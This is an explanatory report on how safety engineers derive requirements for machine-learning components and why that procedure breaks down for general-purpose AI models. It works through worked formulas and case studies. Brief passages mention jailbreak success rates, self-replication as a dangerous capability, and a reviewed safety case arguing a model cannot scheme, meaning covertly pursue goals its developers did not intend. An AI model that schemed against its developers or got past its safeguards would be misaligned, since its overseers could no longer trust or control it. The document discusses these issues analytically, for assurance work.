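# Deriving safety requirements for general-purpose AI models without an enclosing system

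## Hazards, systems and general-purpose models

A safety requirement states what a machine or one of its parts must do, or must never do, to keep the people around it safe. Engineers who build cars, aircraft and medical devices derive these requirements from the ways the finished product could hurt somebody, then assign them to its parts, some of which now run on machine learning. This procedure is hard to apply to general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chat assistants and coding tools, because developers release them before anyone knows most of the products they will be built into or the jobs they will do.

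### The vocabulary, on a syringe pump

A syringe pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. If the rate is wrong, the patient may get far too much of the drug or too little. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses this wrong rate as an example of a hazard, and the field's other basic terms can be explained in relation to it.

The standard definitions come from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by two international standards bodies for people who write other standards. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event is an occurrence that can cause harm, such as the pump running ten times too fast one night while a patient is connected to it. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how many patients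 use the pump and for how long, how often it runs fast, and whether anyone can step in, such as a nurse who hears an alarm and stops the flow.

Safety, on these definitions, is freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a safe pump can still hurt someone. Tolerable risk depends on what a society accepts in a given context, and ISO/IEC also allow for cost and for what engineers can achieve. Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, defines AI safety in almost the same way, as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI. Habli adds that acceptability is a social judgement in which the people who bear the risk, or representatives they trust, should take part.

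The pump as a whole is the system, and its motor, valve, circuits and software are components. Its operating context is the users, environment and conditions its makers intend it for. A ward with trained nurses and a patient's bedroom are different operating contexts, and the same pump can pose different risks in each. ISO/IEC point out that an employer can control risk through training, procedures and protective equipment, but in a home there may be nobody to do that.

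Engineers derive requirements on components by looking for the causes of hazards. In fault tree analysis, they work back from a hazard, such as the wrong dose rate, to the faults that could produce it, such as a sticking valve or a failed resistor that breaks the circuit. Failure modes and effects analysis goes the other way, from a part's known failures to their effect on the whole system. Engineers then change the design, perhaps by adding a second flow sensor so that no single fault can cause an overdose, or they demand more of the part. They might require, for example, that the valve stick open no more than once in so many million hours of use. That number depends on how bad an overdose would be and on what else in the pump would catch it, so engineers can't work it out from the valve alone. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, applies the same reasoning to machine-learning components.

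The results go into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given context. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. They insist that engineers start the safety case when development begins and maintain it until the system is decommissioned. An argument written at the end, because the tests went well, would not be enough.

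### Safety as a property of a system in use

McDermid and colleagues consider one humanoid robot in two workplaces. In a care home, the robot may have to work close to frail people who move unpredictably, so its engineers would limit the force it can apply on contact and scrutinize the integrity of its control software. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to disable the robot's autonomy before maintenance starts and re-enable it from a safe distance. A list of requirements drawn up for the care home could easily leave out that control.

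The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but never software separately, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) explain in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*. It considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft, because hazards lie in the environment of a mechanism. An autopilot can do harm only because it is part of an aeroplane that carries people and can hit the ground. Software still has to meet general standards of workmanship, just as the metal in a part has to be good metal. Bloomfield and Rushby complain that much of the discussion of AI assurance is about workmanship, and too little is about particular systems and what could go wrong in them.

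Participants in a US National Science Foundation workshop agreed that the same action can be a minor inconvenience in one setting and a catastrophe in another, according to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025). One of their examples is a robot spilling water, which matters less in a laboratory than in the home of a person who needs assistance.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, extend this point, mainly to deliberate misuse. Their best example is phishing. A phishing email looks like an ordinary email, and the malicious part is the linked web page or attachment, which the model writing the email has no access to. The only way to make a model refuse all phishing emails is to make it refuse to write emails. They allow exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used.

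O'Keefe (2024), in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, replied that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or the deployment around it. The disagreement seems smaller than the titles suggest, because O'Keefe's point is about where to put a safeguard. A developer can sensibly train a model to refuse certain requests even when the reason for refusing is what someone would do with the answer. But to identify those requests, the developer still needs some understanding of the context outside the model.

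### General-purpose models and the companies around them

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The European Union's AI Act has a more elaborate legal definition, which appears in the European Commission's *Article 3* and covers a model that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into a variety of downstream systems. The Act defines "intended purpose" as the use that a provider intends, including its specific context and conditions, but this term applies to AI systems, and the definition of a model includes no purpose.

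The developer is the company that trains and releases the model. An integrator (the Act's term is "downstream provider") builds the model into a product or service. If a software firm uses a general-purpose model in a tool that summarises hospital notes, the tool is the enclosing system, and the firm can ask what happens to a patient when a summary leaves out an allergy. But the firm does not fully control the model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that the company behind a proprietary model may update it at a time the system's owner did not choose. It also stresses that a model's behaviour depends strongly on the prompts, retrieved documents, tools and workflows around it. The integrator sets these up, and the developer may never see them.

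McDermid and colleagues distinguish between products built by adapting a general-purpose model, products that contain conventional machine learning, and direct use, where people apply a general-purpose model to whatever they like. Direct use has no integrator to carry out a hazard analysis.

Developers of the most capable models publish policies for managing severe risks, called frontier safety frameworks. The evaluation organisation METR introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company published such a policy that September. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. METR (2025), in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. All twelve describe measures to limit misuse of a deployed model. Nine set capability thresholds, which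 are levels of ability at which the developer says it needs stronger safeguards. The dangers they most often cover are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

These frameworks began as voluntary promises and now have some legal force. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bill has inspired similar schemes in New York and Illinois, and that it lets the companies design their own risk management. That may change, since the Governor of California's announcement *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards.

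### Downstream and upstream safety

So two rather different activities are called safety. McDermid and colleagues call the analysis of a system in its context of use "downstream" safety, and the analysis of a model's capabilities apart from any particular use "upstream" safety. The syringe pump and the two robots are downstream cases, and frontier safety frameworks are upstream.

The downstream engineer asks how a fault could lead to a hazard, and controls the risk largely through the system's architecture, with backup parts and independent checks. The upstream evaluator asks what a model can do and how it might affect society if unrestrained. The evidence comes mostly from tests of the finished model, such as benchmarks and "red teaming", in which experts try to make the model misbehave. If the results are bad, the developer trains the model further or puts filters around it. Upstream work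 also covers harms that traditional safety engineering mostly left alone, such as election manipulation, and must keep up with products that change much faster than aircraft do.

The same finding can look quite different to a model developer and a downstream engineer. Google DeepMind's early framework listed one kind of autonomy, a model's ability to acquire resources and run more copies of itself, as a dangerous capability. A downstream engineer would want to know what the copies are for. McDermid and colleagues note that the copies might be drawing pictures of cats or searching for biomarkers of cancer, and that from the downstream point of view nobody can assess the benefit or the risk without knowing the application.

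Numerical targets have the same problem. In downstream work, the target for unsafe failures may be one in a million operations or hours, or lower. In upstream tests of the time, attempts to get round a model's safeguards ("jailbreaks") succeeded at rates in the tens of per cent. McDermid and colleagues do not conclude that these much higher rates are unacceptable, because the acceptable rate depends on the context of use, which the frameworks largely lack. For example, a jailbreak of a recipe assistant may harm no one.

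Upstream research may help downstream engineers identify hazards. It has identified general ways in which models go wrong, such as distributional shift, where a model encounters conditions unlike those in its training data. Distributional shift by itself is too vague to count as a hazard. It becomes usable once an engineer working on a particular self-driving car asks whether French and German road signs differ, and whether a difference could send the car on an unsafe path. McDermid and colleagues would like upstream analysis to supply such classes of failure for downstream engineers to interpret, but they say that how to do this is still a research problem.

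### When the component is the product

If the requirements on a component come from the hazards of its system, where do they come from when the component is the product?

Downstream engineers can answer that whoever builds the system should derive the safety requirements, and Bloomfield and Rushby say roughly this. The developer of a general-purpose model typically does not know the environment in which the model will run, the architecture around it, or which other components could make up for its faults, so application developers must do the early steps of the analysis. The model developer must then find out which general claims about the model would help application developers most.

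This works only if the application developers can do their share, and Habli gives a reason to doubt that they can. Analysing the risks of a narrow AI product from its hazards is challenging but feasible. With general-purpose models, developers often deliberately avoid specifying a purpose, so they do not know how the model will be used. The organisations that deploy the models know the use, but often lack enough access to the model and its training data to estimate how likely harm is. Feakins and colleagues count setting safety requirements among the most significant challenges for safety cases in advanced AI, partly because frontier AI lacks the established standards from which other industries derive requirements.

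Researchers, developers and regulators have nevertheless found several substitutes for the missing system. A developer can assume a context of use, derive requirements for it, and pass the assumptions on for integrators to check. Analysts can widen the system boundary to include the model's users and the services and institutions around them. They can also start from a threat model, a description of how a model could contribute to a harm, typically including an actor, a method and a target. A developer can set capability thresholds and tie stronger safeguards to them. Or a responsible body can decide how much risk to accept and divide that amount into targets for each safeguard.

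## From a system hazard to a requirement on a machine-learning component

All of these substitutes replace parts of an existing procedure, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) describe in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, the University of York method for machine-learning (ML) components. AMLAS has six stages. In the first two, engineers turn the safety requirements on a whole system into requirements on a trained model. The other four cover the training data, training, testing, and installation in the finished product. The method is mainly for models that learn from labelled examples, such as a network that finds people in camera images. In the journal version, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) say that they are concerned with traditional components of this kind rather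 than large language models.

### Deciding what the component must do

For a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing, the engineers begin the first stage with four documents. The first lists the system safety requirements, which come from a hazard analysis of the car and should include how much risk is acceptable. The second describes the operating environment (the roads, weather, light and people who cross). The third describes the car's architecture, including its brakes and its sensors other than cameras. The fourth describes the machine-learning component, which takes in camera images and reports what objects are in them and where.

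With these documents, the engineers can trace how a failure of the component would lead to a hazard. For example, if the detector misses a pedestrian, the planning software does not brake and the car enters an occupied crossing. To control that risk, they give the component an allocated safety requirement. In the AMLAS example, when the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the component must identify pedestrians who are on or close to it, in their correct position. The requirement is not specific to neural networks, so a radar with hand-written software could in principle meet it.

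Hawkins and colleagues do not derive the 50 metres. Paterson and colleagues explain what such a distance depends on, using a stop sign as their example. The car must have room to stop without harsh braking, so the engineers need to know its maximum speed and its worst braking performance on a bad road, neither of which depends on the detector.

The rest of the system also affects how much the component has to do. If a conventional sensor can find the pedestrian too, the engineers can set a weaker requirement on the network. A human supervisor may also justify a weaker requirement, but the engineers have to allow for people's tendency to trust automated systems too much. In cancer screening, the requirement on a model depends on whether an independent clinician checks its output. Hawkins and colleagues also mention models that predict deaths among intensive-care patients with COVID-19. These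 models are highly sensitive to each hospital's admission criteria, which change with the number of free beds.

In AMLAS, the safety case for the component claims that the component meets its allocated requirements in the defined environment. It includes an explicit assumption, labelled A1.1, that the system safety process has identified those requirements correctly. Evidence for A1.1 belongs in the safety case for the whole car. This division of labour is sensible, since a team training a detector is in no position to analyse the brakes, but it means that a component can pass every later check and still be unsafe. For example, if the hazard analysis overlooked people who cross the road 20 metres before the marked crossing, the detector could satisfy its requirement and the car could still hit one of them.

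Hazard analyses sometimes miss hazards. Paterson and colleagues report on an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer whose developers had followed AMLAS. When hospitals began to use it, hazardous conditions emerged that nobody had identified at the design stage. In one, the system classified a cancer correctly but marked too little of the tissue. The team had to re-evaluate its hazard analysis.

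### Putting the requirement in terms a model can meet

Nobody can directly measure whether a neural network identifies pedestrians "in their correct position", so in the second stage the engineers translate the allocated requirement into ML safety requirements, which refer to measurable features of the model's output.

A detector typically reports a person by drawing a rectangle, called a bounding box, around them in the image. The first translation in the AMLAS example therefore limits the size of these boxes. No box may be more than 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. The engineers then refine this into performance and robustness requirements. For performance, the component must place the pedestrian within 5 pixels of the actual position in each image and identify the presence of any person in the defined area with an accuracy of at least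 0.93. Robustness here means performing well on inputs that differ somewhat from the training data, for example because a road has flooded or a sensor has a fault. For robustness, the component must perform as required across the range of lighting expected in operation and identify people whatever their pose.

The width of road that one pixel covers depends on the camera and the distance. If a pixel covers 5 centimetres at a distance of 50 metres, an error of 5 pixels puts the pedestrian 25 centimetres from their true position. With a camera of half the resolution, the same 5-pixel error is half a metre, which could be the difference between the kerb and the carriageway. So the engineers need the system description again at this stage, and a change of camera could invalidate a requirement that seems to concern only the model.

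Engineers then have to validate the requirements by checking that a model which met them would do what the allocated requirement intends. Hawkins and colleagues name two common approaches. Domain experts can review the documents, or engineers can build a simulated system that meets the ML safety requirements and observe it in a set of scenarios. The simulation is most informative if the simulated detector makes every error that the requirements permit, with boxes 10% too big, positions 5 pixels out and some people missed. If the simulated car still stops in time, the translation is probably sound. The test is much weaker evidence for A1.1, because the scenarios usually come from the same description of the environment as the requirements and may have the same gaps.

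Engineers also work back from the model to the system. When they analyse the model's outputs, they may find a type of failure that nobody considered at the system level, and they must then reassess the hazard. They may also find that they have relied on something unstated, such as a sensor always being available, which they must record as an assumption or a further requirement.

### A wildfire detector

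The pedestrian figures are illustrations, but Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues (2023) applied the whole method to a proposed product in *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection*. Eight small satellites photograph the ground, and a neural network on board checks the images for fire. The satellite sends a short text alert to a ground station, which passes it to the fire service. The system analysis identified two hazards: the service could miss an emergency or send firefighters to a false one. These hazards led to four safety requirements on the service.

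| Requirement on the alert service | Requirement on the ML component | Basis for the component's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Locate an active fire to within 200 metres | Mark no point 6 or more pixels outside the real fire | Six pixels cover 180 metres |
| Inform the emergency services within 3 hours of the fire starting | None | Time depends mostly on how often a satellite passes and on communications |
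| Identify 95% of the active fires that the instrument captures | Identify 95% of real fires above an accepted threshold for satellite data | The existing service misses 5% |
| Give false alarms no more often than the existing service | Report at most 52 false fires a month | The existing service's average for the United States |

The existing service is NASA's Fire Information for Resource Management System. Hawkins and colleagues allocated three of the four requirements to the ML component, but only in part, because meeting them also depends on the camera, ground station and communication links. They did not allocate the fourth, timeliness, to the component. They gave it a robustness requirement instead, which is to meet the other three across different land types, fire sizes, amounts of cloud, times of day and seasons.

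This derivation is much more complete than the pedestrian example, and a reader can check it. The location requirement is sound, with a margin of 20 metres. The detection requirement is more doubtful because it has no margin. The service and the component must each identify 95% of fires, so if the component only just meets its requirement, a single alert lost on the way to the ground puts the service below 95%.

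The false-alarm figure has a different problem. Hawkins and colleagues considered a deployment in Oregon, but they took the 52 false alarms from a national total of about 5,000 detections a month. Because Oregon has only a fraction of the country's fires, a detector could meet the requirement there with a much higher proportion of false alarms than the existing service. They also warn that operators who get too many false alarms may start to ignore real ones.

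Timeliness may not be separable from the ML component either. The robustness requirement excludes night-time images. If a fire starts soon after dark, a component that isn't required to work until morning cannot help the service raise the alarm within three hours, however often the satellites pass. Another part of the service might cover the night, but that would have to be shown in the safety case for the whole system, which the paper leaves out of scope. The component's argument therefore depends again on A1.1.

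### How often the component may fail

For wildfire detection, engineers could copy the numbers from an existing service. Where no such service exists, they can calculate a component's acceptable failure rate from the acceptable rate of the hazardous event.

Suppose that the car meets a pedestrian on a crossing *d* times an hour. Engineers call each such occasion a demand on the detector. If the detector misses the pedestrian with probability *p*, there are *d* × *p* misses an hour. Other barriers, such as a separate emergency brake with its own radar, will catch most of these and fail to catch a fraction *b*. The hazardous event, a car driving at a pedestrian with nothing left to stop it, then happens *d* × *p* × *b* times an hour. If the tolerable rate is *T*, this product must not exceed *T*, and so the highest acceptable probability of a miss is

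p_max = T / (d × b)

Suppose *T* is 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one hazardous event in ten million hours of driving. The car meets a pedestrian on a crossing every two hours (*d* = 0.5 per hour), and the emergency brake fails one time in a hundred (*b* = 0.01). Then p_max = 10⁻⁷ / (0.5 × 0.01) = 2 × 10⁻⁵, or one missed pedestrian in 50,000. If the engineers remove the emergency brake, *b* becomes 1 and p_max falls to 2 × 10⁻⁷, or one in five million, so the same detector has to be a hundred times more reliable.

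The second car needs 100 times as much testing as the first. To show with 95% confidence that a failure probability is below p, a tester needs roughly 3/p independent trials without a failure. That is 150,000 encounters with pedestrians for the first car and 15 million for the second. At one encounter every two hours, the second car would need 30 million hours on the road.

The formula's weak point is the assumption that the barriers fail independently. The value of *b* has to be the probability that the other barriers fail when the detector has failed, which can be higher than their overall failure rate. Heavy rain, for example, may obscure the camera's view and make the brakes less effective at the same time. If the emergency brake fails one time in a hundred overall but one time in ten when the detector has missed somebody, the correct *b* is 0.1 rather than 0.01, and p_max drops from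 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁶.

*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) adopts a rule from a technical specification for safety sensors, which requires the probability of acceptable output to exceed 1 − *L*/*D*, where *L* is the permitted rate of dangerous failures per hour and *D* is the rate of demands. This is the same formula without the extra barrier. The paper also considers a monitor that watches the component and stops the machine when something goes wrong. If the monitor is sufficiently independent, the standards allow engineers to treat the ML component as not safety-related and assign its whole safety requirement to the monitor. The formula gives the same result, since p_max reaches 1 when *b* is small enough, leaving the model with no requirement to meet. For redundant networks, Morikawa and Matsubara think independence requires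 real diversity, such as different inputs, or different models trained by separate teams on different data.

Most systems need more than one multiplication. A faulty brake could also send the car into the pedestrian, so the detector can be allowed only part of the total *T*. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) recommends finding the hazards with HAZOP, a structured brainstorming method, and then building a fault tree. The engineers set a tolerable probability for the event at the top of the tree and divide it among the component failures at the bottom. Many divisions will satisfy the same total, so Dong and colleagues suggest trying several to find the most practical one. The requirement on the model therefore depends on which components the designers found practical to improve, as well as on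 the hazard.

The value of *T* has to come from outside the calculation. Dong and colleagues list several principles that regulators use. French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, while the British principle is to make risk as low as reasonably practicable, taking cost and effort into account. Dong and colleagues found no commonly accepted practice for systems that contain machine learning, but thought average human performance was a promising benchmark.

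Engineers must also decide which failures count towards *p*. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) describes a component that reports no stop sign when there is one. This counts as a safety-related failure only if the component also fails to mark its answer as possibly wrong, because a warning would let the rest of the car slow down. *p* is never a property of the model alone, because it also depends on which inputs arrive and how often, which Dong and colleagues call the operational profile. A detector that misses one pedestrian in 50,000 in a sunny city may do far worse in a snowy one. *T*, *d*, *b* and this profile all describe the system and its surroundings, and the developer of a general-purpose model has none of them.

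### The same logic in cars and aircraft

ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification for AI in road vehicles, uses "AI system" more narrowly than the European Union's AI Act does. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) quotes the specification's definition as an "item or element that utilises one or more AI models". An AI system can thus be one part of a car, and the specification calls the larger system around it the encompassing system.

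ISO/PAS 8800 derives requirements in the same direction as AMLAS. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of software that estimates a battery's charge, describes how engineers break down the safety requirements on the vehicle function and allocate the relevant ones to the AI system. If the AI system has trouble meeting them, the engineers revise the safety concept of the encompassing system. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), the specification recommends deriving AI safety requirements from the allocated requirements, the functional requirements, a definition of the possible inputs, the desired safety properties, safety analyses of the AI system, and shortcomings found in operation. The resemblance to AMLAS does not independently confirm the method, because Paterson and colleagues list ISO/PAS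 8800 among the guidance that AMLAS supported.

The specification also has its own version of A1.1. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates and similar targets and assigned them to the AI component. The paper argues that, under the existing standards, nobody has done this for cars at automation level 3, which drive themselves in some conditions and hand control back to the driver in others. If so, engineers for those cars have a procedure for using the targets but no settled way to get them.

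Civil aviation engineers have long set numerical limits on the average probability of a dangerous event, with stricter limits for worse effects. They apply these quantitative safety objectives to hardware, but for conventional software they rely on a rigorous development process instead. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, argues that an ML component needs both the objectives and the process. A fixed neural network always gives the same answer to the same image, so it doesn't fail at random as a worn part does. But the images it gets wrong arrive with some frequency, so the network has something like a failure probability.

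Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. A camera sends images to a network that checks them for the sign. The pilots are supposed to see the signs themselves, and the system is a backup in case they are distracted. An earlier safety assessment therefore rated its failure as minor, a category with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. So the engineers already account for the human barrier, *b* in the formula above, when they judge severity, and dividing by it again later would be a mistake.

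From a fault tree, the failure to confirm a sign gets a limit of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. An aircraft meets two signs on an average flight, so Pai halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is the division of *T* by *d*. The network, however, has more than one chance to find each sign. It processes 12 images during the approach, and the system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of them. The system fails only if the network misses the sign in 7 or more. If *p* is the probability of a miss in one image, and the images are independent, the probability of failure is

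P(fail) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. This reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when *p* is about 0.124. Pai rounds down and requires the network to miss the sign in at most one image in ten, which gives a failure probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵. A limit of two in ten thousand on the system has become a limit of one in ten on the model. This also explains how an accuracy of 0.93 could be tolerable in a pedestrian detector, if it applies to single images and the car takes many of them before it reaches the crossing.

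But the images are not independent. They show the same sign from almost the same angle in the same light, a fraction of a second apart, so a network that misses the sign in one image will often miss it in the next. In the extreme case, where the network finds the sign in all 12 images or in none, the probability of failure is 0.1, which is 500 times the limit. Pai acknowledges the problem but answers that the independence assumption is used only to set the requirements, which engineers must then verify on realistic, correlated images. This works if the engineers measure how often the system fails to confirm a sign across all its images and compare that rate with the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴. If they test only the rate for single images, they could approve a system that is far too unreliable.

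Pai's paper also shows how easily the earlier steps go wrong. The previous assessment, by Dmitriev and colleagues, treated a missing alert as a loss of the alerting function, although an alert can fail to appear while all the equipment is working. It also used a less exact probability model, required 5 detections, and allowed a miss rate of up to 0.19 per image. At that miss rate, the formula above, adjusted for 5 detections, gives a failure probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴, twice the limit. Both assessments covered a small, well-defined system with one job, yet the requirement on the network changed by nearly a factor of two.

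### The semantic gap and the choice of metrics

Some difficulties would remain even if everyone agreed on the hazards and did the arithmetic correctly. In the AMLAS guidance, Hawkins and colleagues describe one of them, the "semantic gap" between what people implicitly want from a component and the explicit requirements they can write down for it. Ordinary embedded software has this problem too, but it gets worse when a machine takes over perception and judgement from a person. A driving instructor can just tell a pupil to watch out for people near the crossing, but an engineer has to decide how near is near, and whether the requirement covers a child on a scooter, someone getting out of a parked car, or someone standing at the kerb who doesn't intend to cross. On an open road there is no obvious end to such questions, and Hawkins and colleagues doubt that anyone can easily write even a credible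 set of requirements, let alone a complete one.

ML developers often leave these decisions to the data. If the training images include children on scooters labelled "pedestrian", the model may learn to count them as pedestrians without anyone defining the term. That is part of the appeal of machine learning, but it works badly for rare events, which may hardly appear in the data and are often the ones that matter for safety. Domain experts and developers also have to decide at the design stage which trade-offs in risk are acceptable, for situations they can only imagine. A human driver or doctor, by contrast, weighs up a situation at the time and is accountable for the decision.

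The AI Clinician is a system that recommends doses of fluids and drugs for patients with sepsis. Paterson and colleagues report that the team behind it found these first two stages of AMLAS a significant challenge. Sepsis is a highly uncertain condition, and clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together which treatments would be unsafe and how the model's recommendations could lead to them.

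The choice of metric is the other persistent problem, partly because safety engineers and ML developers often define and interpret the same probabilistic concepts differently, as *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out. Even the "accuracy of at least 0.93" in the pedestrian example could mean that the detector finds 93% of the people present, or that 93% of all its answers are correct. On the second reading, a detector that never reported anybody would score 0.95 and pass if only one image in twenty contained a person.

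Standard metrics also count errors equally even when their consequences differ. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, misreading a 40 mph speed sign as 30 is much less dangerous than misreading it as 70, yet each counts as one misclassification. They warn against relying on a single measure, since a model can meet the target and still behave in ways nobody intended.

The journal version shows how hard this advice is to follow. For the stop sign, Paterson and colleagues derive three allocated requirements. The detector must find the sign in 95% of images within 80 metres, report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of images, and place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. They then replace all three with one ML performance requirement, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This widely used score combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its reports are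 correct and how well its boxes fit, so a detector could miss more signs, raise fewer false alarms and keep the same score.

Paterson and colleagues recognise that the threshold needs a justification, and propose to show that any box that violates the precision score would also violate the 1.2-metre limit. This seems to be the wrong way round, because it would show that the score is not too strict. For safety, the engineers need to know that every box that violates the limit also violates the score. Paterson and colleagues list how to define precise metrics for ML safety requirements among the open questions.

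## What the derivation lacks when the model itself is the product

The engineers in these examples had some trouble with metrics, but they knew what they were building and had all four of the inputs AMLAS starts from. The developer of a general-purpose model has a substitute for each input, but none is sufficient for the step that depends on it.

| Input | Engineers of a pedestrian detector have | Developer of a general-purpose model has | Step that fails |
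|---|---|---|---|
| System safety requirements, with acceptance criteria | A hazard analysis of the car and a tolerable rate of hazardous events | A description of how the model should behave, and some severe harms to avoid | Setting *T*, the tolerable rate |
| Operating environment | Known roads, weather and speeds | Test prompts, and records of past use if the company hosts the model | Estimating *d*, the rate of demands, and which inputs will arrive |
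| Architecture | Known brakes, radar and planning software | Its own filters and tools, but not an integrator's checks or staff | Estimating *b*, the share of failures that nothing else catches |
| Component role | Finding people in camera images | Responding to almost any request | Defining a failure, and therefore *p* |

### The four inputs in a real safety case

Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes a review by six people who each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They found the safety case unusually explicit among public arguments for deploying a frontier model. They could not tell whether the company had used it to make a deployment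 decision or meant it only as research, so the company may well have relevant unpublished documents. Still, the gaps they found correspond closely to the four inputs.

Hawkins and colleagues say engineers can generally get the acceptance criteria from an existing system, existing standards, or people who understand the setting well. The wildfire team, for example, could copy NASA's service. But no earlier product did everything a general-purpose model does, and the people who understand the settings where it is used mostly work in organisations the developer has never heard of.

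The Google DeepMind safety case does not define "severe harm". In other work the company described it as harm on a scale that affects humanity, and added that society should decide which harms are severe. Barrett and colleagues had to supply their own definition to do the review: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Even this definition doesn't give an engineer a value for *T*, because it specifies which events count but not how often they may happen.

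Developers do write down how they want a model to behave. McDermid and colleagues describe OpenAI's Model Spec, which contains objectives such as benefiting humanity, rules such as protecting people's privacy, and default behaviours. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) distinguishes system requirements, which express what people want a system to do, from safety requirements, which limit the harm it may do in the process. By these definitions, much of the Model Spec consists of system requirements. In Khlaaf's example, a system requirement is that a self-driving car get into the right lane for a turn. The matching safety requirement is that the car not cross a lane boundary if this would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. That limit would be hard to set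 without considering the traffic around the car.

The environment is just as vague. The safety case applies to "internal deployment", but Barrett and colleagues could not find out which teams would use the model, what they would use it for, or who would oversee them. They also could not tell whether the term covered the rest of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees and is responsible for Android, Search and Maps. The rate of demands and the damage from a bad output could both differ enormously between a few research teams and the whole of Google.

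Engineers of self-driving cars define an operational design domain, the conditions in which the car is meant to work. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. Khlaaf argues that general models have too many applications for anyone to evaluate their risk without a similar definition, and proposes a way to write one. It starts with a list of 17 areas of application, from arts and culture to defence. Khlaaf wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use, much as aviation authorities approve each aircraft design individually.

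Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether the "AI model" in the safety case was the language model alone or also included its tools, long-term memory and guardrails. The answer affects both sides of the calculation, because guardrails may catch some failures and so reduce *b*, while tools can let a bad output lead to a harmful action.

The component's role is the easiest input to take for granted. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, explain this through policing. To build a tool that estimates whether someone will reoffend, developers have to define the task, collect labelled examples and measure the errors. This ordinary development work also makes the safety questions answerable, whether or not the developers think of it as safety work. With a general-purpose model, a police force can start sorting child-protection referrals by writing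 a prompt, without anyone having to decide first what a correct decision would be. Safety assurance, which used to come at least partly from building the tool, has become optional.

The model's role also changes. Barrett and colleagues point out that the safety case depends on the model lacking certain abilities, such as awareness of its own situation, that developers are working to add because they make a product more useful.

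Assumption A1.1 is that the system safety process has identified the right requirements. This may be false for a car, but a general-purpose model may have no such process at all. Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers ask for the documents in which engineers identify hazards, quantify risks and derive safety requirements. Google DeepMind had published none of these with its safety case.

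### One model in three uses

Suppose three organisations build products on the same model. The formula from the previous section, p_max = T / (d × b), gives the highest acceptable probability of failure for each. The figures are illustrative.

| Use | *T* (per hour) | *d* (per hour) | *b* | p_max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting hospital letters, which a doctor reviews | 10⁻⁴ | 10 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁴ |
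| Giving dose advice, which nobody reviews | 10⁻⁶ | 10 | 1 | 10⁻⁷ |
| Suggesting recipes | No hazard identified | – | – | No safety requirement |

The hospital tolerates one letter with a dangerous error in 10,000 hours of use. The software drafts ten letters an hour and the doctor misses one dangerous error in ten, so the model may make such an error in one letter in 10,000. The dose adviser may fail only once in ten million answers. This limit is a thousand times stricter because the tolerable rate is a hundred times lower and there is no doctor to catch nine errors in ten. Showing that a failure rate is no higher than p takes about 3/p trials without a failure, which means 30,000 letters for the hospital and 30 million answers for the dose adviser. At ten an hour, testing takes 3,000 hours for the letters and 3 million hours for the dose adviser.

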